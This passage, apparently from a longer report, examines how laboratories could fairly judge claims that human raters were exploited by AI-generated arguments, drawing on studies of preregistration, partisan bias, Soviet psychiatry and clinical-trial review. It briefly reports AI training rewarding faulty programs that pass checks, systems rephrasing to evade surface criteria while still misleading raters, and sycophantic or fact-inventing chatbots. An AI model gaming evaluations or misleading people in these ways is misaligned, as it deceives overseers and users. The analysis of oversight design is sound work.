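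The two most successful methods gave participants a simple rule for reading the qualifications. In the first round, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.5% with one rule and to 74.6% with the other, and both rules reduced the advantage of attractive applicants. When the researchers added party logos to the applications, both rules greatly reduced participants' favouritism towards their own party, though some remained. Five other methods had participants work out their own criteria. Only one of these still had an effect in later rounds, and that effect was small. Telling participants that they would have to justify a decision afterwards had no reliable effect.

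These findings apply to charges of exploitation only by an imperfect analogy. Roy and colleagues could judge each rule by its results because they knew which applicants were better, but nobody can do that for a panel on the ethics of meat. Still, their laboratory contest gives us reason to doubt that "agree on fair criteria first" or "explain your verdict" will restrain the panel's staff much. A rule that the staff can apply without further interpretation is more likely to restrain them.

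One of the two winning rules also led participants to accept only 39% of applicants, although the researchers had asked them to accept about half. A criterion for exploitation could likewise apply equally to both sides of a debate and still lead people to dismiss too many sound judgments from each.

### How well scientists keep to their plans

Scientists use this remedy against "p-hacking", which means running many analyses and reporting only the ones that give a striking result. The name comes from the p-value, a common measure of statistical significance. Many researchers now preregister their studies by publishing a dated plan before they see the data. Roy and colleagues point out that testing 30 useless interventions on two outcomes each, at the usual 5% threshold, would produce about three apparent successes by chance. They therefore ran a second round with new participants, and several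 interventions that had seemed to work in the first round failed.

Researchers often violate their preregistered plans, according to *The Problem of New Evidence*, a philosophical paper which argues that p-hacking is sometimes but not always harmful. In *Comparing Dream to Reality*, Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. Only two followed their plans fully. Of the rest, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none.

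The evidence on results is mixed too. *Preregistration in Practice* (Van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples but did not report fewer positive results, though one would expect fewer if the plans had curbed flexible analysis. Registered Reports look more promising. In this stricter format, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone has results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) found that 44% of Registered Reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, against 96% of ordinary papers. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose the format for riskier ideas, and because guaranteed publication removes the incentive to find positive results.

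For a laboratory, a dated file that nobody reads is therefore weak protection. Someone outside the laboratory should review the criteria before the panel meets and compare them with the verdict afterwards. A departure from the criteria is not always an abuse, since situations arise that nobody foresaw. Tierney and colleagues published their long analysis plan for the hiring study with a list of their departures from it, and an accuser can do the same.

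### New methods of exploitation

A closed list names every method that counts as exploitation, so it misses new ones. For example, a list of the ten empty replies that Zhao's team tried on machine judges would not cover an eleventh. An open clause, such as "or any other manipulative technique", would cover it but would also let the accuser decide what "manipulative" means after seeing who was persuaded.

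In European consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances and applies general tests to everything else. The vagueness of those tests is tolerable because a trader accused under them can contest the accusation in court. A rater whose judgment is said to have been exploited usually has no comparable way to contest the claim.

A laboratory could keep an open clause but attach a weaker consequence to it. If an argument uses a listed method and meets the threshold, the laboratory sets the result aside. If someone suspects an unlisted method, the laboratory may repeat the exercise once, with new raters and without the suspicious feature, and must publish both results. Without the limit of one repetition, a laboratory could keep convening panels until it got the answer it wanted.

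The drawback is that the first use of a new method of exploitation may go unpunished, and the exploited judgment stays on the record beside the second result. This is usually tolerable because critics can still challenge that judgment, but it is more serious when the laboratory is about to use the judgment to make an irreversible decision, such as whether to release a model. The laboratory can then postpone the decision until the second panel has finished, without declaring anyone in the first panel exploited.

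### Criteria that manipulators can read

Manipulators can learn what to avoid from published criteria. This is a real danger with AI systems because training rewards whatever passes the checks, as it rewarded faulty programs in the study by Wen and colleagues.

Publishing some criteria helps a manipulator more than publishing others. If a criterion forbids false statements and an AI system responds by making only true ones, the raters are better off. But if it forbids arguments above a certain length or with certain emotional words, the system can comply by rephrasing and mislead people as much as before. So the objection to publication is mainly a reason to choose criteria that are hard to evade, and those based on surface features rarely are.

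Some details can stay secret at first. A laboratory might publish the rule against false statements but not the list of statements it will check, just as an examiner publishes the syllabus but not the questions. To prove later that it did not choose the statements to suit the verdict, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the list in advance. This is a short code computed from the text, and it would be different if the text were changed. Once the panel has finished, the laboratory releases the list, and anyone can recompute the code to check that it matches.

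The criteria should not stay secret, even with a fingerprint. Raters and outside critics could not object to an unfair criterion until someone had already lost their vote because of it. Secrecy would also give little protection against the developer's own system if the people who train it can read the criteria.

### Unfair criteria, fixed in advance

A rule fixed in advance can still be biased. A laboratory could, for example, ban appeals to guilt months before the panel meets, knowing that the ban will burden only one side of the debate about meat.

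The experiments on commitment offer little reassurance here, because their participants could not predict whom their criteria would favour. Uhlmann and Cohen gave both the streetwise and the educated background to men and women, so a participant who committed to education could not know whether this would help the man. In Ebersole's experiment, either research method could turn out to favour home care. People who draft real criteria are seldom so uninformed. They often know which side relies on emotion, which uses technical language and which has richer sponsors, so they can predict whom a rule will catch before seeing any answers.

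Drafters are less able to foresee whom the criteria will catch if they write one set for many subjects. A rule against appeals to guilt may suit a laboratory that dislikes arguments against meat, but it would also apply to arguments for foreign aid or against tax evasion, some of which the laboratory probably likes. Drafters who must use the same rule for twenty panels have less reason to tailor it to one. They can also ask people from opposing sides whom each criterion would burden, before anyone has a result to defend.

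Neither measure guarantees fair criteria. A laboratory whose staff share an outlook may sincerely write criteria that favour that outlook on every subject, and committing to them would then make the bias more consistent. Advance publication does let critics examine the rule before it affects anyone and point to its exact wording when they object.

### Changing the text

No text will last unchanged, so the rules for amending it belong in the first version. Romania's Constitutional Court, which had no prior rules on what manipulation of voters would justify, had to settle the standard and the case together when it annulled the 2024 presidential election. A laboratory can avoid this with a short rule:

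> A change to the criteria applies only to panels that begin after the laboratory publishes it. The notice gives the old and new wording, the reasons for the change and any case that prompted it.

The rule depends on when the panel began, not when it reaches a verdict. Otherwise an accuser with a doubtful case could delay the verdict, amend the criteria and then win. Naming the case that prompted each amendment lets readers see patterns, such as five consecutive amendments that each followed a result the laboratory disliked.

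Accusers may try to get round the rule by calling a change a clarification. If "false statement" has so far meant a factual error, extending it to cover a true but misleading average in effect adds a new criterion. Any new reading that would alter the verdict on a judgment already given should be treated as a change and wait for the next panel.

When a laboratory relaxes a criterion, it is safer to let old verdicts stand as a record of what the text required, even though many legal systems apply a new law to old crimes when it reduces the penalty. If relaxed criteria applied to past cases, a laboratory could relax one whenever doing so would bring back judgments it likes. Leaving past dismissals in place seems harsh if the laboratory has decided, for example, that its ban on appeals to guilt was a mistake. It should therefore publish the panel's result both with and without the discarded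 judgments, and convene a new panel if the question still matters.

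## Applying the same test to the accuser's own views

A laboratory can publish its criteria months in advance and still use them only against people it disagrees with. Its staff also have opinions about eating meat, from documentaries, colleagues, advertisements and conversations with AI systems. If a hidden sponsor is a reason to discount the panel's judgment, it is also a reason to discount a staff member's opinion that relied on a report secretly paid for by meat producers.

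Few people would object in principle to applying the same test to the accuser's own views. People disagree about what this requires, partly because "treating both sides the same" can mean three different things.

### Criteria, scrutiny and totals

Equal criteria apply the same wording, threshold and consequences to judgments on either side of a question, including the accuser's own. Equal scrutiny means looking equally hard for violations on each side. Equal totals mean that each side ends up with the same number of verdicts against it.

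Suppose a laboratory collects 100 arguments against eating meat and 100 in favour, and ten on each side contain a false statement. If the staff check 80 of the arguments against meat and 20 of those in favour, they will find about eight false statements in the arguments against and two in the arguments in favour. They used the same criteria throughout and every verdict is correct, but their list makes opponents of meat look four times as dishonest as its defenders.

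People search for faults unevenly without meaning to. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in two experiments that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them and so judge them weaker. An accuser who does this may well find real faults, which makes the habit hard to notice.

A definition should apply the same criteria and the same scrutiny to both sides. Its text must not mention any conclusion or group, and it must say that it covers the accuser. To scrutinize both sides equally, staff can check every argument, or a random sample from each side, before they know which ones changed people's minds. The definition should not require finding the same number of violations on each side, because one side may have broken the rules more often. A laboratory that had to produce equal numbers would then have to excuse real violations on one side or invent some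 on the other.

### Neutral rules with unequal results

The best evidence against requiring equal totals comes from social media. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags about the 2020 US presidential election, half supporting Donald Trump and half Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024).

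The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, so those totals alone don't show political bias. Professional fact-checkers rated the sites, and because critics might suspect them of leaning left, the researchers also got ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople. The result was the same, even when only Republican laypeople judged the sites, according to MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*. A policy against low-quality links would therefore have affected Trump supporters more even if Twitter had ignored politics.

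The researchers did not rule out bias by Twitter, and the university's summary calls unequal sanctions "not diagnostic of bias one way or the other". Their argument also relies on Republicans and Democrats having largely agreed about which sites were unreliable. An accuser who says that one side of the debate about meat simply exploits people more often would similarly need both sides to agree on what counts as exploitation. Such agreement is feasible for false statements, but much harder for something like "emotional pressure".

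A study of X (formerly Twitter) shows both how often users challenge each party's posts and how often those challenges succeed. X lets users propose corrections, called Community Notes, and publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes proposed on posts by Republicans and Democrats. About 60% were on Republican posts. Of those, 10.4% were published, compared with 6.8% of the notes on Democratic posts. If Democrats were just keener to complain, one would expect more of the notes on Republican posts to be weak and fewer to succeed. Republicans had written about 70% of the posts that received a published note.

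A laboratory can make the same comparison if it publishes three figures for each side: how many arguments it examined, how many accusations it made and how many of those succeeded. A low success rate on one side suggests that accusers are bringing weaker cases against that side. The comparison is not conclusive, because one side's violations may be more blatant and so easier to prove. But critics can learn much more from it than from the totals.

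Totals can also miss unfairness altogether. On election night in 2020, Trump's supporters reposted one of his tweets word for word. *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* found that Twitter put warnings on some of the copies and not on others, although most had appeared within the same ten minutes. The researchers found this inconsistency by comparing identical posts. Party totals would not have revealed it, because every copy took the same side.

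### Seeing bias in other people

Psychologists have found that people are bad at noticing when their own views fail a test like this, so even a conscientious accuser may miss it.

Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a nine-point scale, the students' mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Students in a second survey also thought themselves less biased than their classmates, but no less prone to procrastination or fear of public speaking. The researchers suggest that people can usually tell when they are procrastinating but seldom notice a bias while it is affecting them.

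In another experiment, 91 students compared their characters with those of other Stanford students, and 79 rated themselves better than average. Pronin and her co-authors then told them that most people overrate themselves in this way, and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 thought it would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. Some of the other 60 may have been better than average, but probably not all of them.

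The third experiment comes closest to an accusation of exploitation. Pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the researchers then told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. Students in those pairs believed that the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own (3.57). When the researchers asked instead whether each opinion was "self-protective", the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

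These samples are small and mostly from one elite university, but *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) reports that other researchers have often found the same pattern, including in children.

People also think that others are easier to mislead. *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2023) reports surveys of British and American adults in which 77% thought people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they were, and 18% thought the reverse. The researchers caution that some of the 77% are right. Still, participants who saw a larger gap between themselves and others tended to worry more about misinformation, with correlations of about 0.3. Likewise, the people most eager to claim that an evaluator was exploited may be those who feel most immune to exploitation.

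How much influence people admit to also depends on whether they approve of it. *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses* (Moser, Paul and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed earlier studies of advertising. When being swayed by an advertisement was undesirable, people thought it affected others more than themselves, by 0.83 standard deviations. When the advertisement had a socially desirable message, they thought it affected themselves more, by 0.47 standard deviations in a set of only seven results and by 0.16 in a larger set of 33. An accuser may therefore describe a film that changed their own mind about farming as educational and a similar film for the other side as manipulative.

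People react the same way to AI systems. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues had 3,285 people talk about politics with chatbots that agreed with them or challenged them. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Yet the agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting one-sided facts. Accusers who rely on their sense of which system is biased will tend to overlook bias in systems that agree with them.

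Expertise is not a good reason to exempt an accuser from the test. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who reported more experience with physics, logic or probability answered questions in those fields more accurately but were no better at resisting an AI system's arguments. By contrast, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that self-rated experts moved less towards the AI's recommendations. But moving less can reflect stubbornness as well as knowledge, and an expert who holds a view for bad reasons may be the hardest person to persuade.

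### Testing the accuser first

The accuser should apply the test to their own view of the question before anyone rules on the panel. They write down that view and everything they remember that shaped it, such as books, films, news reports, conversations with AI systems and colleagues' opinions. Then they check each item against each published criterion. For example, they check whether a news report contained a false statement about farms, or whether a film hid who paid for it.

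The list should record events, not feelings. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) traces the blind spot partly to people looking inward for signs of bias, although bias tends to work unconsciously. An accuser who asks "did this sway me unfairly?" will usually find no sign that it did. They can more easily say whether they read a particular report, and another person can then check the report. Someone who holds the opposite view should also be able to add items, because the accuser will forget some.

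The criteria may also require evidence that a false statement raised agreement. This is hard to show for one person, because nobody can observe what the accuser would have believed without the report. But the laboratory can compare new raters who read the report with the statement to new raters who read it without, as it would for the panel's argument.

If the accuser's view fails the test, the consequence should be the same as for the panel's. For example, the laboratory could no longer use that view as its reason for finding the panel's answers suspicious. But this wouldn't show that the panel's judgment was sound, because both the accuser and the panel could have relied on false statements.

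A laboratory that picks accusers who know their own weaknesses would still need to test those accusers' views. In the *Bias blind spot* questionnaire, people rate how strongly they and the average American show each of 14 biases, and their score is the difference between the two ratings. A low score suggests some humility, but it doesn't show where a person got their views on meat.

### Hiding the names and the conclusion

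The people who rule on the charge can also be biased by their own preferences. As far as possible, they should decide without knowing who made the judgment, who complained about it or which conclusion it supported.

The evidence for this comes from research on "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, such as by enrolling them in a programme unless they opt out. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, asked people how ethical such methods were in general. Participants thought a method more ethical when the accompanying example suited their politics than when it did not. Practising policymakers showed the same bias. When the researchers removed the partisan cues, liberals and conservatives judged the methods alike.

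The conclusion of a whole argument is hard to hide, but many criteria apply to only part of an argument. A fact-checker can verify or reject the claim that "no pig farm in this country gives its animals straw" without seeing the essay it came from. The fact-checker might still guess which side the claim supports, so the laboratory should mix it with claims from other essays, some supporting each side. Another person can check whether the essay named its sponsor.

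Adjudicators need the full text for some decisions, such as whether a misleading average was central to the argument or a passing remark. They will then know which side the argument takes, so the laboratory needs another way to check whether this affects their verdicts.

### The side-swap test

In a side-swap test, adjudicators assess the same method of influence with the conclusion reversed, and the laboratory compares their verdicts. If they call a method exploitation mainly when it leads to one conclusion, they are probably reacting to the conclusion rather than the method.

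*The Curious Politics of the 'Nudge'* (Fox and Tannenbaum, 2015) describes an experiment on nudges in which some participants read about encouraging poor people to enrol in food stamps and others read about encouraging wealthy people to claim tax breaks on capital gains. Liberals and conservatives tended to favour opposite examples. A person could object to one example for reasons unrelated to party, since one helps people in need and the other helps people who already have money, but that difference should push liberals and conservatives in the same direction. A laboratory should therefore include adjudicators from both sides of the question, because a difference in judgment that reverses with the adjudicators' own views is much stronger evidence of bias than one they all share.

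To build a matched pair for the meat panel, the laboratory lists every feature of the suspect argument that the criteria mention. It then writes a second argument with the same features and the opposite conclusion. If the original contains the false claim that no pig farm in the country gives its animals straw, the second can contain the claim that every pig farm does. If some farms provide straw and others do not, both claims are false in the same way. If an animal-rights group secretly paid for the original, a meat producers' association can be the secret sponsor of the second. The laboratory randomly assigns each adjudicator only one version, because someone who sees both will probably realise what the test is for and make the verdicts match.

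AI systems make such pairs easy to produce. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports research showing that chatbots can persuade people towards either side of an election. But giving a model the same instructions for both versions does not guarantee a fair pair. One of the researchers, David Rand, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more factual claims eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing others. If a laboratory asks for ten facts on each side and only one side has ten good ones, the adjudicators may condemn the other version for good reason.

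Differences in quality cause a similar problem. Adjudicators may find an unfamiliar argument more suspicious than a familiar one, or mistake a clumsy argument for a manipulative one. The laboratory can ask other people to rate the accuracy and strength of the two versions beforehand. Those raters must also come from both sides, because Edwards and Smith found that people tend to judge unwelcome arguments as weaker.

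Sometimes nobody can write a convincing pair of arguments. For example, to match an argument against eating meat that appeals to guilt, an argument in favour could try to make vegetarians feel guilty about ruining farmers, but few people would write that except to complete an experiment. Such a failure is evidence that the rule burdens one side, and the people who drafted it should have to defend it openly or drop it.

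With only 20 adjudicators on each version, a gap of 30 percentage points could still be due to chance, so a laboratory should use many pairs and decide in advance how large a gap matters. Even a large gap does not show which verdict is wrong, since the adjudicators may have been too harsh on one version or too lenient on the other.

Adjudicators can also do a rough version of the test in their heads. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found that prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair as possible. Doing the test mentally needs no extra resources, but it leaves no verdicts for outsiders to compare.

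### Tests that discredit everyone

An adjudicator who condemns every argument will pass the side-swap test. So will a definition that counts a judgment as exploited whenever anything besides the merits affected it. Everyone's upbringing, friends and mood affect what they find convincing, so this definition would also count the judgments of the panel, the accuser and whoever wrote the definition as exploited.

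The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave an example from his own career. As a student he chose Oxford over Harvard, and he later noticed that most Oxford philosophers of his generation accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most of those from Harvard rejected it. Cohen thought he had good reasons for accepting it, but he also thought he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. He found this hard to reconcile with his confidence in those reasons.

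In philosophy, a debunking argument undermines a belief by explaining where it came from. Guy Kahane wrote in a 2011 paper on evolutionary debunking that such an argument needs two premises, that some process explains why a person holds the belief and that this process does not track the truth. Critics of common moral intuitions have argued, for instance, that evolution explains why people recoil from harming someone with their own hands, even to save several others. Kahane replied that evolution may equally explain the belief that suffering is bad, on which many of these critics rely. A debunking argument against a few moral beliefs can easily extend to all of them, including those of the person making it.

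The accusation "You only think so because an AI system gave you a fluent essay" has the form of a debunking argument, and it can extend to the accuser, whose own view may owe just as much to fluent essays. Applying the charge to everyone would leave no judgments to use, but an accuser who applies it only to opponents needs to explain why their own view is exempt.

Katia Vavova, another philosopher, offers a way to limit such arguments. She distinguishes between having no independent reason to think a belief is reliable and having good reason to think it is mistaken. Almost any belief lacks independent support if one sets aside enough of what the person already thinks, but good reason to think a belief is mistaken requires specific evidence of error. If a rater relied on a false statement about farms, that is some evidence of error. Having grown up near a pig farm is not, since people who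 live near farms may know more about them.

An overly broad test does little to identify exploited judgments. Suppose 20% of a panel's judgments are exploited, and a broad test flags 95% of those but also 80% of the sound ones. A flagged judgment then has only about a 23% chance of being exploited, barely above the original 20%. A narrower test that flags 60% of exploited judgments and 5% of sound ones would raise that chance to 75%, although it would miss 40% of the exploited judgments.

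Even without an answer key, a laboratory can look for signs that its test is too broad. Before using the test on the panel, it can run it on judgments that both sides consider sound and on a selection of its staff's own views. If most of these fail, the laboratory should narrow the criteria instead of making exceptions for itself.

### Values the accuser thinks mistaken

Some people would reject equal treatment on principle, perhaps because they think changing a wrong value does less harm than corrupting a right one. Wei Dai, who has argued that adversarial inputs probably exist for human values, came close to this view. He would not want to corrupt people who broadly share his moral outlook, but he might be willing to manipulate someone whose values are very likely wrong, such as a person who only wants to maximise the complexity of the universe or the glory of their god.

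Dai's whole comment is more careful than the remark alone, which sounds like a licence to manipulate opponents. He said only that he "might" accept this, especially if the other person was trying to do the same to him. He also worried about people who do not share his concern about corrupted values, and said he did not want their values corrupted either. Most importantly, he called it manipulation whoever was doing it. His opinion of someone's values affected whether he would object to manipulating them, but not what he counted as manipulation.

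A definition of exploitation needs to separate whether an argument broke the rules from whether it did good. A laboratory may believe that an argument containing a false statement did some good because it turned people against a cruel practice. It can say so publicly and let others disagree. But if it leaves the argument off its list of exploitation cases for that reason, readers cannot tell that the argument broke the rules.

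Dai also pointed out an imbalance between people who are open to moral argument and people who are not. Someone who thinks their values need no further development can tell their AI to block any message that might change those values. Dai wants to keep learning, so he cannot do this and remains exposed to manipulation.

Rating panels have a similar imbalance. Laboratories usually look for exploitation among raters who changed their minds, so the most open-minded raters face the most scrutiny. But a false statement can also keep someone from changing their mind. For example, a meat-eater might dismiss a sound argument because they believed a false claim in an advertisement that every farm provides straw. A laboratory that scrutinizes both sides equally has to look for such cases among the raters who didn't change their minds.

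## Choosing who decides whether a judgment was exploited

Even with fixed criteria and matched arguments, someone must decide whether a judgment was exploited. A laboratory can appoint a person from outside its staff, but outsiders can depend on the laboratory nearly as much as employees do, and they can also err for reasons unrelated to money.

### Four sources of dependence

The most familiar source of bias is the laboratory's control over the adjudicator's job. If the laboratory chooses the adjudicator, pays by the case and decides whom to hire next time, the adjudicator has an incentive to reach the verdict the laboratory wants. A fixed term and a fee that does not depend on the verdict weaken this incentive.

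Control over the evidence can matter as much as the choice of adjudicator. Suppose the laboratory sends the adjudicator only the six paragraphs it has marked as manipulative in a sixty-paragraph essay. Even an honest, unpaid adjudicator could then reach the wrong verdict. The adjudicator needs the whole essay, whatever the raters wrote about it, and a sample of the arguments that the laboratory did not complain about.

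An adjudicator may also share the accuser's view. Someone who finds the case against eating meat absurd will readily believe that an evaluator was tricked into accepting it. A declaration of financial interests will not reveal this bias.

Finally, an adjudicator usually has to read the disputed argument, so an argument that misled the panel may mislead the adjudicator too. The accuser can also influence the adjudicator. An adjudicator who first reads the laboratory's memo on how an essay manipulates people will probably find manipulation in the essay.

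### Soviet psychiatry

From the late 1960s, Soviet police and security agencies sent hundreds of dissidents to psychiatric hospitals. Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR* describes the usual pattern. The authorities arrested someone on a political charge, such as "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda", and had psychiatrists examine them, often at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow. After a perfunctory trial without the defendant present, the court committed them indefinitely to a special hospital under the Ministry of Internal Affairs.

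Much like a verdict of exploitation, the diagnosis attributed a person's opinions to a fault in the person, so nobody had to answer the opinions. The consequences were far more serious, since a dissident lost their freedom, while a rater loses only a vote.

The psychiatrist Loren Roth led an American delegation to the Soviet Union in 1989. His tribute to a colleague who went with him, *Jonas Rappeport* (2021), quotes the delegation's report. In some patients, Soviet psychiatrists had treated writing books or demonstrating for reform as at once a symptom ("delusion of reformism"), a diagnosis ("sluggish schizophrenia") and a crime. This is a pure outcome criterion, because the psychiatrists took the opinion itself as proof of illness.

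Soviet psychiatrists worked for the state that made the accusation. *The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses* (Reddaway, 1989) retells a case from the government newspaper Izvestia. A Communist Party official wanted a former timber-yard director "taken out of circulation" for voicing undesirable ideas at an election meeting. A deputy police chief telephoned a psychiatrist, who committed the man to hospital without having seen him. The psychiatrist later said, "What's one to do, if one's given an order?" Reddaway counters that many Soviet psychiatrists had found ways to avoid taking part without doing anything heroic.

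A second Soviet psychiatrist asked to review a diagnosis would often have been just as dependent on the state as the first. *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (van Voren, 2021) reports that a small group of state-favoured psychiatrists dominated the field and monopolised its contacts with the outside world.

### What the 1989 delegation found

The delegation re-examined 27 people, 15 still in hospital and 12 recently released. Soviet doctors had diagnosed 24 of the 27 with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say*. The Americans found no mental disorder in 14 people, five of them in hospital and nine released. The other three released patients had fairly mild symptoms that would not usually justify involuntary treatment in the West.

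Human Rights Watch reports that the delegation found severe psychotic disorders in nine of the 15 people in hospital, so it did not reverse every Soviet diagnosis.

The delegation was itself far from independent by the tests above. The US State Department sponsored it and, according to Human Rights Watch, pressed it to tone down its more critical conclusions. Roth writes in *Jonas Rappeport* that the delegation expected to find "proof" of the alleged abuse. Reddaway, one of its members, had co-written two books making the allegation. The Soviet side also controlled much of the evidence. It withheld or delayed important patient records and gave the delegation no working access to police files. Patients in two special hospitals told the delegation of threats to punish anyone who complained.

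But the team's procedures made its findings harder to dismiss. Each of its three interviewing groups included an American research psychiatrist, a forensic specialist and a psychiatrist who had trained in the Soviet Union and emigrated. They used structured interviews, often lasting five hours, and applied published American and international criteria. Soviet psychiatrists could watch in silence, question the patient afterwards and discuss the case. Roth refused to let them interview patients first or jointly because he feared they would intimidate the patients. The delegation and the Soviet doctors also depended on opposing sides, so they were unlikely to make the same mistakes.

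According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Have Been Cut, Team Says*, the Soviet government replied that the Americans had accepted every patient's statements at face value. This objection is reasonable for the events before an arrest, which the team could check only with relatives and whatever records it received. It is weaker for the diagnoses, since Soviet psychiatrists had sat in on the interviews.

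The 14 cases support the charge that Soviet psychiatry had confined people without a medical reason, but they don't show that half of all Soviet psychiatric patients were healthy, because the Americans had asked for people whose cases already looked suspicious. Roth told reporters that these were perhaps the best-known cases and that nobody could be sure of seeing them all (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Psychiatrists Arrive for 1st Tour of Soviet Hospitals*). The authorities had released 17 of the 37 patients on the American list before the team arrived, though the team still interviewed most of those 17.

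The delegation had more trouble determining whether the abuse was still going on. Roth told a congressional commission that it had not yet ended. Human Rights Watch, which was highly critical of Soviet psychiatry, thought the mission had neither proved nor disproved this.

### "Brainwashing" and the psychologists

In the United States, the people who alleged a hidden influence had much less power, and the adjudicators mostly rejected their claims. The word "brainwashing" became popular in the 1950s to explain why some American prisoners in the Korean War seemed to adopt their captors' beliefs. Margaret Singer, a psychologist, and Richard Ofshe, a sociologist, later applied the idea to religious groups that did not physically hold their members. In their view, a group's techniques could produce a convert's faith by overcoming the convert's will.

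In the mid-1980s, the American Psychological Association set up a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion and made Singer its chair, although she was a leading advocate of the theory she was asked to assess. In early 1987, before ruling on her report, the association signed a court brief that called her theory scientifically meaningless. It soon withdrew its signature for procedural reasons. If it wanted an independent assessment, the association should not have appointed an advocate as chair or signed the brief before ruling on the report.

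Thomas (1986), in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, told the task force that most members of the association's ethics board considered the report good. Two outside experts and two board members then reviewed it and found serious deficiencies. In a memo of 11 May, the American Psychological Association (1987) rejected the report because it lacked scientific rigour and an "evenhanded critical approach".

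Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, one of the two outside reviewers, tended to agree that various gurus were dishonest, but he did not think psychological theory could yet support that moral judgment. His criticism carries extra weight because he sympathised with the side he ruled against. The other reviewer, Jeffrey Fisher, wrote "Who's to say what constitutes exploitation?" beside a passage on the motives of people who influence others. He also remarked that the report itself sometimes seemed to use deceptive and indirect persuasion.

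The memo established that this report did not meet the association's standards, but the board said it lacked enough information to take a position on whether religious groups manipulate their members.

### United States v. Fishman

Stephen Fishman faced eleven counts of mail fraud and planned an insanity defence. He said the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him, and he wanted Singer and Ofshe to testify. The rules of evidence required Judge Jensen (1990), in *United States v. Fishman*, to decide whether scientists generally accepted their theory.

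Judge Jensen depended on neither witness for his job, and both sides could submit evidence. The defence produced many statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists who agreed with the theory, and the government produced as many from others who disagreed. To decide between them, Jensen relied heavily on the professional associations, including the psychologists' association, which had rejected Singer's report. He dated the rejection to October 1988, although the memo is from May 1987. The weaknesses of the association's procedure therefore carried over into the court's evidence, and an independent judge cannot fully correct for them.

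The court excluded all testimony based on the theory. Ofshe could not testify at all, partly because he was not a mental health professional. Singer could still describe her examination of Fishman and give her opinion of his state of mind, as long as she did not use thought reform to explain it. The court found that the defence, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that the theory was generally accepted. It did not decide whether Scientology had manipulated Fishman, or whether such manipulation is possible.

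Jensen also considered the experts' claim that they could determine scientifically how much non-physical pressure would overcome the will of a person with a given personality. The judge compared a mugger with a knife to a harmless beggar. Almost everyone gives money to the mugger, and people generally agree that this is coercion. Only some people give to the beggar, and scientists had no agreed way to tell whether any of them had lost their free will.

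No adjudicator, however independent, can check a laboratory's claim that an essay "overrode" its raters' judgment. A charge of deception is easier to try. In 1988, the California Supreme Court let a former member of the Unification Church go to trial on whether deception had led him to submit to coercive persuasion and so lose his ability to decide independently.

### Outside committees in clinical trials

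Medical researchers have measured how much difference outside reviewers make. In many drug trials, doctors at each hospital, known as local investigators, decide whether a patient's tumour has grown or whether heart failure caused a hospital stay. A central committee then reviews the same events, usually without knowing which treatment the patient received.

*Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared the committees' verdicts with those of local investigators who knew which treatment each patient was receiving. A hazard ratio below 1 means that the cancer progressed or the patient died at a lower rate on the new drug. In 92 reports, the investigators' hazard ratios averaged 0.95 times the committees' (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.98). If the committee's verdicts gave a ratio of 0.80, the investigators' would typically give 0.76.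 In 74 reports on how many patients' tumours had responded to treatment, the two sets of verdicts gave the same result on average (ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.09).

So investigators who knew which treatment patients received slightly exaggerated one benefit and did not measurably exaggerate the other. The true bias could be larger, because many trials that used both kinds of reviewer published only one set of results. Funada and colleagues could use 62% of the eligible reports on progression and 54% of those on response.

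Outside reviewers make even less difference when nobody knows which treatment each patient is getting. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* describes a double-blind trial in advanced stomach and oesophageal cancer, where the two sets of reviewers disagreed about 8 of 147 patients and their assessments gave hazard ratios of 0.39 and 0.40.

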